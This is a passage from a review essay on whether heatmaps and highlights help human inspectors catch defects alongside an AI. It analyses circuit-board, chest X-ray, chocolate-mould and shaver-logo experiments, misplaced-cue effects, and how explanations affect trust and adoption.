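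The AI made five mistakes on the 200 boards, rejecting three good ones and passing two defective ones. The 22 workers without heatmaps therefore saw 110 wrong verdicts in total, and the published rate implies that they overruled 95 of them. The 26 workers with heatmaps overruled 126 of 130. Both groups caught most of the AI's mistakes, so most of their own errors were on boards that the AI had classified correctly.

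The detection rates confirm this. The workers without heatmaps missed 111 defects in total. The AI had missed at most 15 of these, so at least 96 were on boards it had correctly flagged with a score below 90. These workers approved at least one in six of the defective boards that the AI had flagged, compared with about one in fourteen for the workers with heatmaps.

A likely reason is that a low score doesn't show where the defect might be. A worker who sees a score of 80 and finds nothing wrong after a few seconds may decide the AI is mistaken. With a heatmap, the worker can go straight to the suspect component and compare it with the reference photograph.

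Some of the gain might therefore have been possible without a heatmap. If the workers had known that the score was right on 195 of the 200 boards, they might have searched longer before overruling it. No group in the experiment was told this, and none was shown the location in a simpler form, such as an arrow.

With a heatmap, a worker missed two defects on average, as many as the AI alone, and rejected about one good board, compared with the AI's three. That is a small improvement for 16 minutes of work. But the workers and the AI mostly missed different defects. If the factory had rejected every board that either the worker or the AI rejected, it would have caught about 99% of the defects, with three or four false rejects per 200 boards.

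These comparisons depend on very few AI mistakes. The difference in overruling rates is statistically significant across workers, but all the workers saw the same five wrong verdicts. Five other mistakes, such as missing defects hidden under a reflection, might have given a different result.

### What the Siemens heatmap measured

In the supplement, Senoner and colleagues explain how they computed the score, and it did not come from a deep neural network. They took 200 further photographs of good boards, 50 of each type, and measured how similar each test board was to them. Their measure was the structural similarity index, a standard formula that compares two image patches x and y:

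SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) ÷ ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂))

Here μ is a patch's average brightness, σ² is its variance, σₓᵧ is the covariance of the two patches, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The index is 1 for identical patches. If a component is missing, the test board shows an even, bare surface where the good board shows a detailed part. The covariance is then about zero, so the index is also close to zero. Senoner and colleagues rescaled the index to run from 0 to 100 and chose 90 as the cutoff.

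The heatmap was an anomaly map. Both the map and the score came from a comparison with good boards, so the map was closely tied to the score. The faithfulness tests on wafers showed that the link between a Grad-CAM heatmap and a CNN's output is much less certain.

The paper calls the score a "black box" because the workers could not see how the AI arrived at it. It also argues that the heatmap added no information "from an AI perspective", since the score was the same in both groups. But the heatmap did give workers new information, because a single number cannot show a location. The experiment is good evidence that people inspect a part better when they are shown where it differs from a good one. It is much weaker evidence that attribution maps of deep networks help, because those maps may highlight something other than the defect.

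Circuit boards also suit this kind of map unusually well. Two good boards of the same type look almost identical, so a large difference usually means a defect.

### Exclusions, fatigue and the missing unaided group

Senoner and colleagues excluded eight of the 56 workers under preregistered rules. Six ran out of time, five of them in the group without heatmaps. Another approved every board, and the last scored far below the rest of the heatmap group.

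The gain in balanced accuracy stayed between 6.3 and 8.1 points and remained significant under every other combination of the exclusion rules. The gain in detection is less robust because the groups are so small that one person can make a noticeable difference. If the analysis includes the very weak worker who used the heatmap but still leaves out the other seven, the gain falls from 11.0 to 8.6 points and is no longer significant.

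The session also lasted only 35 minutes, not a whole shift, and about 14% of the boards were defective, more than the workers would normally see. *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* (2023), an overview of research that included shaver inspection at Philips, reports that people labelled images less accurately as time went on, which the researchers attributed to fatigue. A heatmap might help tired inspectors more, or they might look only at the highlighted spot, but the session was too short to show which.

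The factory experiment had no group working without AI. One shift had too few workers for a third group, and Senoner and colleagues wanted the two groups they cared about most to be as large as possible. The results therefore can't show whether the score alone helped the workers, distracted them or made no difference.

### The same boards with people from outside the factory

A repeat of the experiment did include an unaided group. Senoner and colleagues recruited participants in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They inspected the same 200 boards and earned a bonus for correctly labelling defects. Of the 861 people who started, 430 remained after the researchers excluded those who dropped out, failed the tutorial, ran out of time or approved every board, along with one very poor performer.

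| | No AI | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 142 | 151 | 137 |
| Balanced accuracy | 72.4% | 81.4% | 87.6% |
| Defects detected | 53.6% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

The score alone improved balanced accuracy by 9.0 points, and the heatmap added roughly six more. The heatmap also led participants to overrule 79.1% of the AI's wrong verdicts, up from 65.8%, again without slowing them down. As in the factory experiment, these figures come from the same five AI mistakes.

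All three groups did worse than the AI alone. Even with heatmaps, these participants found fewer defects than the factory workers with only the score, who detected 82.0%. Experience therefore helped at least as much as the heatmap in finding defects. The absolute figures are hard to generalise because half of the original participants were lost, but the larger groups give stronger evidence of a difference between score and heatmap than the factory experiment alone.

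### Radiologists with Grad-CAM

The paper's second main experiment used a real deep network with a post-hoc explanation. In it, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which contained at least one. A DenseNet121 supplied a score for each image, and 52 of the radiologists also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
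|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| Lesions detected | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |
| Healthy images flagged | about 32% | about 23% | 7.0% |
| Wrong AI verdicts overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% | – |

The heatmap improved radiologists' balanced accuracy by 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3), entirely by reducing false alarms. It did not help them find lesions. Both groups flagged far more healthy images than the AI did, though the group with the heatmap flagged somewhat fewer. Senoner and colleagues suggest that radiologists are cautious because missing a lesion has more serious consequences than a false alarm.

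Radiologists with heatmaps also overruled slightly fewer of the AI's mistakes, whereas the factory workers with heatmaps overruled more. The AI again made only five mistakes (three false alarms and two missed lesions), so this could easily be due to the choice of images. Still, the result doesn't suggest that a Grad-CAM map helps experts recognise when a network is wrong.

The team checked the maps against those from two other attribution methods on the eight images in which the AI detected a possible lesion. The average correlation was 0.92 with DeepLIFT and 0.63 with LRP, but agreement between attribution methods is weak evidence that the maps are faithful to the model.

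*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review of medical studies, also found both positive and negative effects of explanations and displays of uncertainty. For a manufacturer mainly worried about missed defects, the radiologist experiment is less encouraging than the circuit-board experiment, but its AI and heatmap are closer to what a deep-learning inspection system would use.

### Chocolate moulds in Dresden

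Senoner and colleagues did not control whether the heatmap marked the right place, so they could not measure the harm from a wrong one. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld controlled this in two experiments at TU Dresden, each with 30 participants from the university's volunteer pool (*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, 2023).

The participants inspected photographs of a mould with 81 chocolate bars in three rows. A faulty mould had one small defect on one bar. Before each photograph, participants saw a message with the AI's classification of the chocolate as faulty or okay. They then had up to five seconds to decide. In half of the main trials, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the message was "faulty".

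Müller and colleagues wrote the verdicts and placed the boxes themselves instead of using a real AI, so they could create five situations in fixed proportions. The most interesting was the misplaced highlight, where the mould was faulty and the verdict was correct, but the box surrounded an intact bar elsewhere. Jia and colleagues show a real example of this from Grad-CAM, on a wafer with a central defect.

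The first experiment used six types of fault, and some were much easier to see than others. Participants made errors on 4.1% of the air bubbles but on 45.3% of the fractures. The photograph was also unevenly lit. Participants did some inspection without AI before, between and after the two main blocks, which may have encouraged them to rely on their own judgement. For the second experiment, the team copied one bar to all 81 positions, used only fractures, and dropped the unaided rounds. They also increased each main block from 90 to 150 moulds.

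The table gives the share of wrong decisions by participants.

| Situation | Share of moulds | Exp. 1, verdict only | Exp. 1, with box | Exp. 2, verdict only | Exp. 2, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault, correct verdict, box on the fault | 46.7% | 19.3% | 5.0% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Fault, correct verdict, box on an intact bar | 10.0% | 17.2% | 27.4% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Fault, AI missed it, no box | 10.0% | 23.3% | 25.9% | 43.1% | 50.9% |
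| No fault, correct verdict, no box | 23.3% | 1.9% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| No fault, AI flagged it, box on an intact bar | 10.0% | 7.9% | 8.1% | 9.5% | 6.7% |

Only the changes in the first two rows were statistically significant. In the second experiment, a box on the fault almost eliminated errors, while a misplaced box nearly doubled them. Both effects were smaller in the first experiment, where most faults were easier to see.

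The boxes also saved time. In the second experiment, correct boxes cut the average decision time from 3.2 seconds to 1.2. On good moulds that the AI had wrongly flagged, it fell from 4.1 seconds to 3.1. In both experiments, participants were also slightly faster on good moulds without a box. Müller and colleagues suggest that the absence of a box reassured people when they knew the system could draw one.

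Over all the moulds in the second experiment, the boxes cut the error rate from 24.3% to 12.5%. If the five situations are weighted equally, however, the boxes made almost no difference, with error rates of 23.2% and 23.5%. The average benefit depends on how often highlights are misplaced, which the researchers chose in this experiment.

### What participants looked at

Müller and colleagues recorded eye movements to find out why people missed the faults. In the second experiment, when the highlight was misplaced, participants looked at the real fault on 53.6% of the moulds, compared with 74.9% when they had only the verdict. They also spent less time looking at the rest of the mould, 1.6 seconds instead of 2.6. The drop of 21 percentage points in how often they looked at the fault is nearly as large as the 25-point rise in errors, so most of the extra errors probably happened because people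 never saw the fault, rather than because they saw it and misjudged it.

The same pattern was weaker in the first experiment. Participants looked at the real fault on 75.5% of the moulds with a misplaced highlight, compared with 85.8% of those without a highlight, and again spent less time on the rest of the mould.

When the highlight was misplaced, the participants seem to have checked the box, found an intact bar, and concluded that the verdict "faulty" was wrong. The verdict was correct on all of these moulds, so the participants would have accepted it if they had trusted the AI blindly. The same reasoning, that an intact bar means a wrong verdict, gave the right answer when the AI had flagged a good mould. The box shows an intact bar in both situations, so an inspector has to search the other 80 bars to tell them apart.

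Searching outside the box would have been worthwhile in this experiment. Boxes on intact bars were equally common on good and faulty moulds, so when a box showed only intact bars, there was still a 50% chance of a fault elsewhere. But the participants did not know these proportions and had only five seconds to search many bars.

A few people hardly searched beyond the box, others searched thoroughly, and most were in between. The 54.1% error rate is an average, so not every inspector would miss about half of these faults.

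Müller and colleagues found that, with the boxes switched on, participants missed about as many faults when the highlight was misplaced (54.1%) as when the AI had wrongly passed the mould (50.9%). When participants saw a correct "faulty" without a box, the error rate was only 29.3%. A misplaced highlight therefore did harm by cancelling the benefit of a correct "faulty".

The experiments isolate the effect of a misplaced highlight very well, but the conditions were artificial. The participants were volunteers with no stated inspection experience, and two-thirds of the moulds were faulty. The red boxes were sharp and all the same size, unlike the blurred regions of a Grad-CAM map. On a line where faults are rare, people might search less after finding no fault in the box, though experienced inspectors might know better where else to look. The size of the effect in a factory is therefore uncertain,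 but it is unlikely to disappear altogether. Müller and colleagues cite studies of mammography, luggage screening and military surveillance in which people also overlooked targets outside a marked area.

### Shaver logos at Philips

In *Enhancing manual revision in manufacturing with AI-based defect hints*, Rožanec, Zajec and colleagues (2022) compared heatmaps with a different kind of aid at Philips. They studied the manual review of products that a model is not confident enough to decide on. They compared how well two groups of people with different skills and levels of education performed, and how they perceived the task.

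*Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence Architecture for Industry 5.0 Applications* (2022) describes the prototype and summarises the results. The reviewer saw a good shaver logo, the logo under inspection, and one of three hints: a Grad-CAM heatmap, an anomaly map from DRAEM, or the most similar labelled image. The defects were double and interrupted prints. The team also mixed in synthetic images to break up long runs of good logos, which could make reviewers stop paying attention.

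The similar image worked best:

- Mean labelling time rose by 30%.
- Precision, the share of items labelled defective that really were, tripled.
- The F1 score doubled.
- The number of unidentified defects fell by more than 80%.

These are large improvements, but they start from a low level. Precision cannot exceed 100%, so if it tripled, it was at most 33% before. At least two-thirds of the logos people originally labelled defective were therefore good. By the same reasoning, the original F1 score was at most 0.5. Reviewers who already do well have much less room to improve.

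The most effective hint was a similar image shown with its label, not a post-hoc explanation. The software found the most similar image with the structural similarity index, the same measure used for the score at Siemens. This gave the reviewer an example to compare and, in effect, a second opinion, because a close match labelled "double print" strongly suggests a double print. The benefit could have come from the example or the second opinion, and a group that saw the image without its label would have helped to separate the two.

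The summary gives no separate results for Grad-CAM and DRAEM, so the heatmaps may have helped less than the similar image, or not at all. It also does not split the results by participant group or state how many people took part, noting only that it was hard to get even a "few people" through the lengthy experiments. The result supports including similar images in a larger trial, but does not yet justify choosing them over heatmaps.

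### The experiments compared

Only the radiologist experiment measured the effect of adding a post-hoc heatmap of a real deep network to that network's score. The heatmap did not help the radiologists find more lesions. The strongest results for industrial inspection come from an anomaly map and from boxes that the researchers placed by hand.

| Participants | Task | AI and visual aid | Comparison | Result with the visual aid |
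|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 Siemens workers | 200 circuit boards, 28 defective | Real similarity score, anomaly map | Score only | Detection rose from 82.0% to 93.0%, balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% |
| 430 people recruited online | The same 200 boards | The same score and map | Score only, and no AI | Detection was 77.7%, against 66.4% with the score and 53.6% without AI |
| 113 radiologists | 50 chest X-rays, 7 with lesions | Real deep network, Grad-CAM | Score only | Detection stayed at 90.4%, balanced accuracy rose from 79.1% to 83.8% |
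| 30 volunteers in Dresden | 90 chocolate moulds per condition, six fault types | Simulated verdicts and boxes | Verdict only | Errors fell from 19.3% to 5.0% with correct boxes and rose from 17.2% to 27.4% with misplaced ones |
| 30 other volunteers in Dresden | 150 chocolate moulds per condition, fractures only | Simulated verdicts and boxes | Verdict only | Errors fell from 32.7% to 1.9% with correct boxes and rose from 29.3% to 54.1% with misplaced ones |
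| Two groups with different skills and education | Philips shaver logos | Grad-CAM, DRAEM anomaly map or similar labelled image | The three hints with one another, and the original labelling | The similar image did best, with over 80% fewer unidentified defects and 30% more time |

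## When a highlight helps an inspector and when it misleads

A highlight affects where an inspector looks first and when they stop looking. If it marks the defect, the inspector finds it almost immediately, but if it marks an intact area, the inspector checks there, finds nothing, and may stop before reaching the real defect. Psychologists had studied this problem long before Grad-CAM, because detection software was already marking medical images, baggage X-rays and pictures of terrain.

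### Earlier research on visual cues

Müller and colleagues summarise about thirty years of this research. In mammography, when software marked healthy tissue in an image that contained a cancer elsewhere, readers tended to conclude that the patient had no cancer. In baggage screening and military terrain monitoring, people likewise found more of the marked targets but missed more of the unmarked ones, an effect known as attentional tunnelling.

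The cues that help most also do the most harm when they are wrong. In one radiology experiment, a full circle around a suspected tumour worked better than a dashed circle or two vertical bars, but readers also missed more tumours outside it. Both the benefit of correct cues and the harm from misplaced ones are greater in difficult searches. In the chocolate-mould experiments, both effects more than doubled when only the hardest type of fault was left.

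The effect of a highlight also depends on the inspector's skill. In one mammography study, cues helped weaker readers but made the strongest perform worse. A factory that tests highlights only on new inspectors could therefore overestimate how much they help experienced ones.

Marks on harmless objects can cause false alarms. In a picture of terrain, a tree can look like a person, so a mark on the tree may persuade someone to report a person. This didn't happen with the chocolate, where an intact bar looked intact even inside a red box. Brushed steel is probably more like terrain, because a reflection can look like a scratch.

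A cue can also affect how people judge a target they have already found. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, participants were more likely to mistake a cancer for a benign mass when the software had marked the wrong place.

### Why people stop searching early

*Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew, 2024) tested whether the harm depends on how reliable the cues are. In the study, 163 people looked for a T among rotated Ls on a noisy background that imitated breast tissue. Each display had 12 letters, and a third of the displays contained a T. One group saw no cues. For the other two groups, a red circle appeared on every display with a T. It marked the T 75% of the time for one group and 25% of the time for the other. Participants knew that the circle could be wrong, but not how often.

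| | No circles | Circle right 25% of the time | Circle right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| T found when the circle marked it | – | 84% | 89% |
| T found when the circle marked an L | – | 62% | 42% |
| T found overall | 63% | 67% | 78% |

A misplaced circle cut detection from 63% to 42% when the circles were usually right, but did no measurable harm when they were usually wrong. On displays with a circle but no T, people with reliable circles gave up after an average of 3.3 seconds, compared with 4.4 seconds in the group without circles. They also gave up early on displays that had no circle, so reliable circles made them search less in general.

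Giving up early was partly sensible. The experiment's proportions imply that when a reliable circle marked an L, a T was present elsewhere only 20% of the time, compared with 43% for the unreliable circles.

On a production line, this chance could be much smaller. In the earlier example of 10,000 parts, the system flags 45 defective parts and 199 good ones. Suppose it misplaces the highlight on 5 of the defective parts. An inspector then sees 204 parts with a highlight on an intact area, and only 5 of them (about 2.5%) have a defect elsewhere. Stopping at the highlight is the right decision for the other 199, and the inspector may never hear about the 5 missed defects. Even a careful inspector could therefore get into the habit of not searching the rest of the part.

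### What 68 user studies found

*How explainable AI affects human performance* covers studies that used real neural networks and attribution methods and measured how well people did a task, not how much they liked the maps. It excludes studies with simulated highlights, such as the chocolate experiments. It sets no minimum quality standard for the studies it includes, and only about half of them reported statistical analyses.

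Of the 68 studies, 47 compared heatmaps with no explanation:

- 55% found a benefit.
- 70% found no effect.
- 30% found harm.

The figures add up to more than 100% because a study could find a benefit in one condition and harm in another. They show how often each outcome occurred, but not how large the effects were.

How much heatmaps helped people depended largely on the task. In studies where people had to judge the AI, for example by predicting its answer or deciding whether it was biased, heatmaps helped most consistently with finding biases. They rarely helped when people had to judge the image itself. They gave no convincing benefit for recognising everyday objects or telling similar birds apart, and they usually didn't help medical experts. But they did help people learn to distinguish similar categories when researchers used them as feedback during training.

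In one study, people estimated ages from photographs of faces. A heatmap can highlight wrinkles, but it doesn't show how many years they should add to the estimate. Similarly, once an inspector has found a scratch, a heatmap doesn't show whether it is too deep.

Heatmaps helped people judge images mostly when the AI's prediction was correct, because the map is then more likely to show the evidence they need. When the network is wrong, the map can make its answer look well supported. In one medical study, heatmaps led doctors to diagnose disease in healthy images.

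Highlights helped people judge the AI mostly when its prediction was wrong. Users can spot the error when the highlight falls on a caption or the background. But highlights did not help when a network confused two similar species of fox, probably because the maps looked almost the same for right and wrong answers.

The review has little evidence on searching for small defects because it had to exclude the target-detection studies it found. Their design did not separate the benefit of the heatmap from the benefit of the AI itself. The review's discouraging results for images therefore come mainly from recognition tasks, whereas the cue experiments tested whether people could find a target.

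### How many highlights can be misplaced

Suppose a correct highlight lowers the miss rate by b percentage points, a misplaced one raises it by c points, and a share m of the highlights on defective parts are misplaced. The average change in the miss rate is

m × c − (1 − m) × b

This is negative, meaning that people miss fewer defects, as long as m is below b ÷ (b + c).

| Experiment | b | c | Break-even share of misplaced highlights |
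|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate moulds, six fault types | 14.3 | 10.2 | 58% |
| Chocolate moulds, fractures only | 30.8 | 24.8 | 55% |
| Letters, circle right 75% of the time | 26 | 21 | 55% |
| Letters, circle right 25% of the time | 21 | 1 | 95% |

In both chocolate experiments, about 18% of the boxes on faulty moulds were misplaced (9 of 51 and 15 of 85). The formula gives an average drop in misses of about 10 points in the first experiment and 21 in the second. By this standard, a factory could use an attribution method that misplaced half of its highlights and still have fewer misses.

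That conclusion is too generous, mainly because real highlights don't go wrong at random. They probably go wrong most often on images of rare or faint defects that the network handles badly. Moher and colleagues point out that these may also be the images people find hardest.

In a hypothetical batch of 900 ordinary scratches and 100 hairline cracks, inspectors without highlights miss 5% of the scratches and 40% of the cracks. The highlights are always correctly placed on scratches and reduce the miss rate to 1%. On cracks, 80% of the highlights are misplaced. Inspectors miss 10% of the cracks with a correct highlight and 65% of those with a misplaced one.

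| | Missed without highlights | Missed with highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Scratches | 45 | 9 |
| Cracks | 40 | 54 |
| Total | 85 | 63 |

Only 8% of the highlights are misplaced and total misses fall by a quarter, but inspectors miss 14 more cracks. If the scratches are cosmetic and the cracks can break the part, the highlights have made inspection worse. A factory should therefore calculate the break-even point separately for each type of defect.

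The formula also treats c as fixed, but in the letter experiment c rose from 1 to 21 points as the circles became more reliable. More reliable highlights will probably reduce the total number of misses, but inspectors will be more likely to miss a defect when its highlight is misplaced. The letter experiment didn't test circles that were right 95% or 99% of the time, so it is unclear whether c would keep rising at those levels.

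Finally, the formula leaves out defects that the AI doesn't flag. Participants in the chocolate experiments missed slightly more of these when the system could draw boxes. The increase was not statistically significant, but if it is real, it reduces the benefit.

### Why the factory and laboratory results differ

The Siemens workers had to find a small fault among many components, and they missed 18% of the defects without the heatmap, so a correct highlight could help them a lot. The heatmap was probably in the right place most of the time, so it probably didn't mislead them often.

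The radiologists already found 90.4% of the lesions without a heatmap, so even a perfect one could have added less than 10 percentage points. They also had to decide whether a visible shadow was a lesion, and knowing where it is doesn't answer that question. Their false alarms may have dropped for a reason similar to why decisions on good chocolate moulds got faster. A highlight on plainly healthy tissue makes a suspicion easier to dismiss.

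In the chocolate experiments, the search was hard and a fixed share of the boxes were misplaced, so the boxes caused both substantial help and substantial harm. Most of the image tasks in the 68-study review involved little searching, so a highlight could not help much.

Before buying anything, a factory can check why its inspectors miss defects by showing them some of the ones they missed, this time with the correct location marked. If the inspectors now recognise the defects, they had trouble finding them, and accurate highlights should help. If they still pass the parts, they need clearer acceptance limits or better reference images.

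### Remedies tried in inspection

There is very little evidence from inspection itself. Rožanec and colleagues tried one such remedy at Philips by mixing in synthetic images, but the published summary doesn't separate the effect of the images from that of the hints.

*Human-Centered Explainability for Industrial Inspection* (Aharari, 2026) proposes showing operators more evidence when the network is less confident. The designs are for inspecting trays of frozen seafood and oxygen indicators in food packaging. Above a confidence of about 0.90, the operator sees only the verdict and a few figures. Between 0.60 and 0.90, the screen adds a faint overlay, and below 0.60 it automatically shows the full evidence. For high-risk products, it shows the full evidence at any confidence up to 0.90.

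The paper presents prototypes and a plan for evaluating them, but doesn't test them with users. The design would reduce clutter, but it shows the most prominent highlights on the images where the network is least certain, which may also be where the highlights are least reliable. One study in the 68-study review found that heatmaps made people agree more with low-confidence predictions and less with high-confidence ones.

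### Remedies borrowed from other fields

**Judging before seeing the AI.** Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, trained 20 students to look for cancers in mammograms. Each student viewed 1,000 images per condition, 100 of which contained a cancer. The software marked 60 of the cancers correctly, marked the wrong place in 20 of the images, and left 20 cancers unmarked. Students missed 21% of the cancers when they answered once before seeing the marks and again afterwards, compared with 29% when they saw the marks from the start. False alarms did not change significantly.

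The improvement may be smaller than it looks. The two averages seem to give equal weight to the correct, misplaced and missing marks, although correct marks were three times as common as either of the others. If so, weighting by frequency gives about 17% and 20%. The students also missed more of the correctly marked cancers, 11% instead of 6%, perhaps because they were reluctant to change their first answer. Judging first could therefore increase misses overall when highlights are nearly always right.

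In another experiment by Kunar, students missed more cancers when the marks were optional (32%) than when they appeared automatically (26%), though they also raised fewer false alarms. They asked to see the optional marks on only 34% of the images.

Committing to an answer first doesn't stop people from abandoning it either. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) had 108 people answer 20 questions each about meal planning for diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. When the AI was wrong, participants who had first answered correctly switched to a wrong answer in 94 of 203 cases (46%).

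**Showing uncertainty.** Chen and colleagues then gave each participant one of six kinds of support. The 18 people who saw the AI's confidence became significantly more accurate. This is encouraging, but the AI's confidence in a verdict doesn't show whether a highlight is in the right place. The 68-study review includes one method that shows how uncertain the heatmap itself is. People did better with it than with a standard heatmap, although the task was not inspection.

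A general warning may help a little. Moher and colleagues describe an experiment in which people told to ignore the cues made fewer errors when the cues were wrong, but the cues still influenced them. An inspector who ignored the highlights entirely would also lose their benefit.

**Marking several candidate regions.** In *Errors in visual search*, Li, Wolfe and Hulleman (2025) had 20 participants search for Ts and put a yellow square around each of 24 letters, which showed where to look without favouring any letter. The squares reduced misses only for the faintest Ts. Eye tracking suggested that they mainly led people to letters they would otherwise have skipped.

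A factory could do the same by outlining every solder joint or chocolate bar, and it wouldn't need a neural network if the parts always lie in the same position. The squares in the experiment could not mislead anyone, because the T was always inside one of them. If a network picks three candidate regions instead, the defect may lie outside all three, and the experiment doesn't show what people would do then.

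Some indirect evidence suggests that planting test defects might keep inspectors searching, because it makes defects less rare. Kunar cites a laboratory study in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Kunar also cites a clinical study in which researchers slipped a mammogram with a known cancer into normal reading, and trained readers missed it 30% of the time. That study did not test whether planting reduces misses.

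Measurement is probably the better reason for a factory to try it. If engineers plant defective parts with deliberately misplaced highlights, and similar parts with no highlight, the difference in miss rates estimates c for their own inspectors and products. They would need a fair number of parts, because with 40 planted parts and a miss rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error on that rate alone is about 15 percentage points either way. They would also have to remove every planted part from the line, including those the inspectors pass.

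## What an explanation layer does to trust, complexity and safety assurance

Developers often add heatmaps to an inspection system so that people will trust it. Whether more trust is good depends on how reliable the system is. Trust is an attitude, usually measured with a questionnaire, while reliance is the inspector's behaviour in following or overruling the system's verdicts. Trust is warranted if it tracks reliability, so that an inspector trusts the system more on defects it classifies well than on those it classifies badly.

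Suppose a network is right about 98% of scratches but only 60% of hairline cracks. An explanation that makes inspectors more confident about both will lead them to accept more correct verdicts on scratches and more wrong ones on cracks. A useful explanation would have to raise their trust in the scratch verdicts and lower it in the crack verdicts.

### How trust, reliance and reliability come apart

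An explanation can raise trust without containing any information. *Explainable AI*, by Dvorak, Kopp and colleagues, cites an experiment in which empty explanations produced about as much trust as real ones. Such trust is unwarranted because people would feel it whether the system was good or bad.

An explanation doesn't necessarily help people judge when to rely on the AI either. In the chest X-ray experiment by Senoner and colleagues, the AI made few mistakes, and radiologists who saw a Grad-CAM heatmap overruled no more of them than radiologists who saw only the AI's score.

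An odd-looking map can have the opposite effect and lead people to reject a correct verdict. In the chocolate-mould experiments, participants overruled more of the correct "faulty" verdicts when the box surrounded an intact bar. The researchers reported decisions, so the result shows a drop in reliance. Lower trust is a likely reason, but there is little direct evidence for it.

Operators may also blame the network for a fault in the explanation. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from the European research project EXPLAIN, reports that designers see the model and its explainer as separate but that operators often don't. If Grad-CAM highlights the wrong corner of a part, an operator may conclude that the network relied on that corner, even if it used the right region.

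Wrong explanations can also do harm after people stop working with the AI. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) cites research in which wrong explanations given with correct advice led people to adopt faulty strategies, which they kept using without the AI.

### A language model that explains the heatmap

Truss and colleagues tested whether a written explanation makes AI visualisations easier to understand. In August 2026 they recruited 128 people online and showed each person seven visualisations, once alone and once with an explanation. Some participants first saw all seven alone, and others first saw them all with explanations. One visualisation was an anomaly map of a circuit board from the Siemens experiment. The others were a marked-up biography and five charts on subjects such as credit risk and bike rentals.

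GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model that can also read images, wrote the texts. For each text, it received the picture, a description of the model and the task, and a prompt with six headings, from what the AI does to what the result means in practice. After each picture, participants rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood how the model worked and how much they trusted its prediction.

| Average rating | Picture alone | Picture and text |
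|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 3.61 | 3.96 |
| Trust | 3.76 | 4.01 |

Both gains were statistically significant. Understanding rose most for the circuit board, by 0.53 points from a low start of 3.37. An earlier run with 63 people and texts generated by an older model, GPT-4o, produced gains of 0.43 points in understanding and 0.30 in trust.

The ratings measure how well people felt they understood the pictures. Truss and colleagues didn't test whether participants could read the map correctly, notice a wrong prediction or make better decisions. Nearly all of the gain in trust was associated with the gain in felt understanding, and they acknowledge that the logical-sounding text may have created only an illusion of understanding.

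The circuit-board text may also have raised trust by reporting good results. The prompt had asked for performance figures, so the text ended with the gains in accuracy and defect detection from the Siemens factory. People will probably trust a system more after reading that it works well, whether or not the text helps them understand the map. The picture alone came without these figures, so a fairer test would give them to participants both times.

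It is also unclear how closely participants read the texts. The circuit-board text is about 200 words long, but participants spent on average only about 5% longer on pages with a text, and the difference was not significant. The text may have saved them time puzzling over the picture, or they may have skimmed it. Of the 128 participants, 53 failed at least one attention check, although the results were similar without those 53.

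Participants who rarely used explanation tools gained the most, which fits the idea that beginners need more help. But 59% of this online sample said they used such tools at least weekly. This seems implausibly high, so some of them probably misunderstood the question.

A text like this is most likely to be useful during training, because an inspector on the two-hundredth board of a shift already knows what the yellow areas mean.

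### Whether explanations decide adoption

Manufacturers are often said to hold back from deep learning because they can't see how it works. In *Explainable AI-Driven Quality and Condition Monitoring in Smart Manufacturing*, Ahangar, Farhat and colleagues (2026) call this opacity a major barrier to trust and acceptance in industry. They applied four attribution methods to a network that classifies castings, and the resulting maps highlighted blowholes, cracks and uneven textures. For a second network, which locates defects on metal surfaces, the maps also showed some attention to reflections on glossy parts. The team left studies of operators' trust out of the project, so the results can't show whether anyone became more willing to use the networks.

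Dvorak and colleagues doubt that explainability drives AI adoption in general. Their argument, published by Offenburg University, is based on literature up to 2022, not on a survey of manufacturers. They point out that a company needs usable data and skilled staff before it can use AI, and that smaller companies often lack both. Explainability doesn't provide either, but they expect it to help where a demand for transparency is holding a project back.

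They also suggest asking, before adding explanations, how serious a wrong decision would be, whether anyone has time to read an explanation before acting, and what that person already knows. If a machine sorts parts without human involvement, there may be no operator whose trust matters. A process engineer reviewing last week's rejects, however, has time for a slow and detailed method.

The EXPLAIN Project's industrial partners, who worked on eight use cases between 2022 and 2025, are more optimistic. They report that explanations make adoption considerably more likely. Their opinion carries some weight because they built and tried out prototypes, but they had joined a project on explainable AI, and the guidebook contains no adoption figures. Even these partners recommend getting the AI to perform well before adding explanations. They also want better usability and decisions to justify the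 cost, and point out that a rule-based system is sometimes enough.

One use case was circuit-board inspection in the Netherlands. The prototype showed a heatmap beside an image of a compliant component, and users found the reference image very helpful. The inspectors also wanted to know which inspection criterion the board had failed, who had labelled the training data and when the model was last updated. A heatmap shows none of this, but a short data sheet could list the last two with almost no computation.

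*A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling* (Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues, 2025) draws on two years of workshops and interviews with automotive, aerospace and coatings companies. A major concern in those discussions was that people would lose their skills as machines took over inspection. In response, the team drew up ten principles, including understandable AI output, clear roles, training and records of past cases. The paper proposes a design but doesn't test it.

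None of these works compares companies that received explanations with similar companies that did not, so the effect of explanations on adoption remains unknown. A supplier could measure it by offering the same inspection system with heatmaps at some plants and without them at comparable plants, then checking a year later how many plants in each group still used the system and how often inspectors followed its verdicts.

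### What the layer adds to the system

An explanation layer is another piece of software between the camera and the inspector, and it can go wrong independently of the network.

Someone has to choose the explanation method, its layer or baseline, the colour scale and the threshold below which the display stays blank. Changing one of these settings, such as DeepLIFT's reference image, can greatly change what inspectors see without changing any of the network's verdicts.

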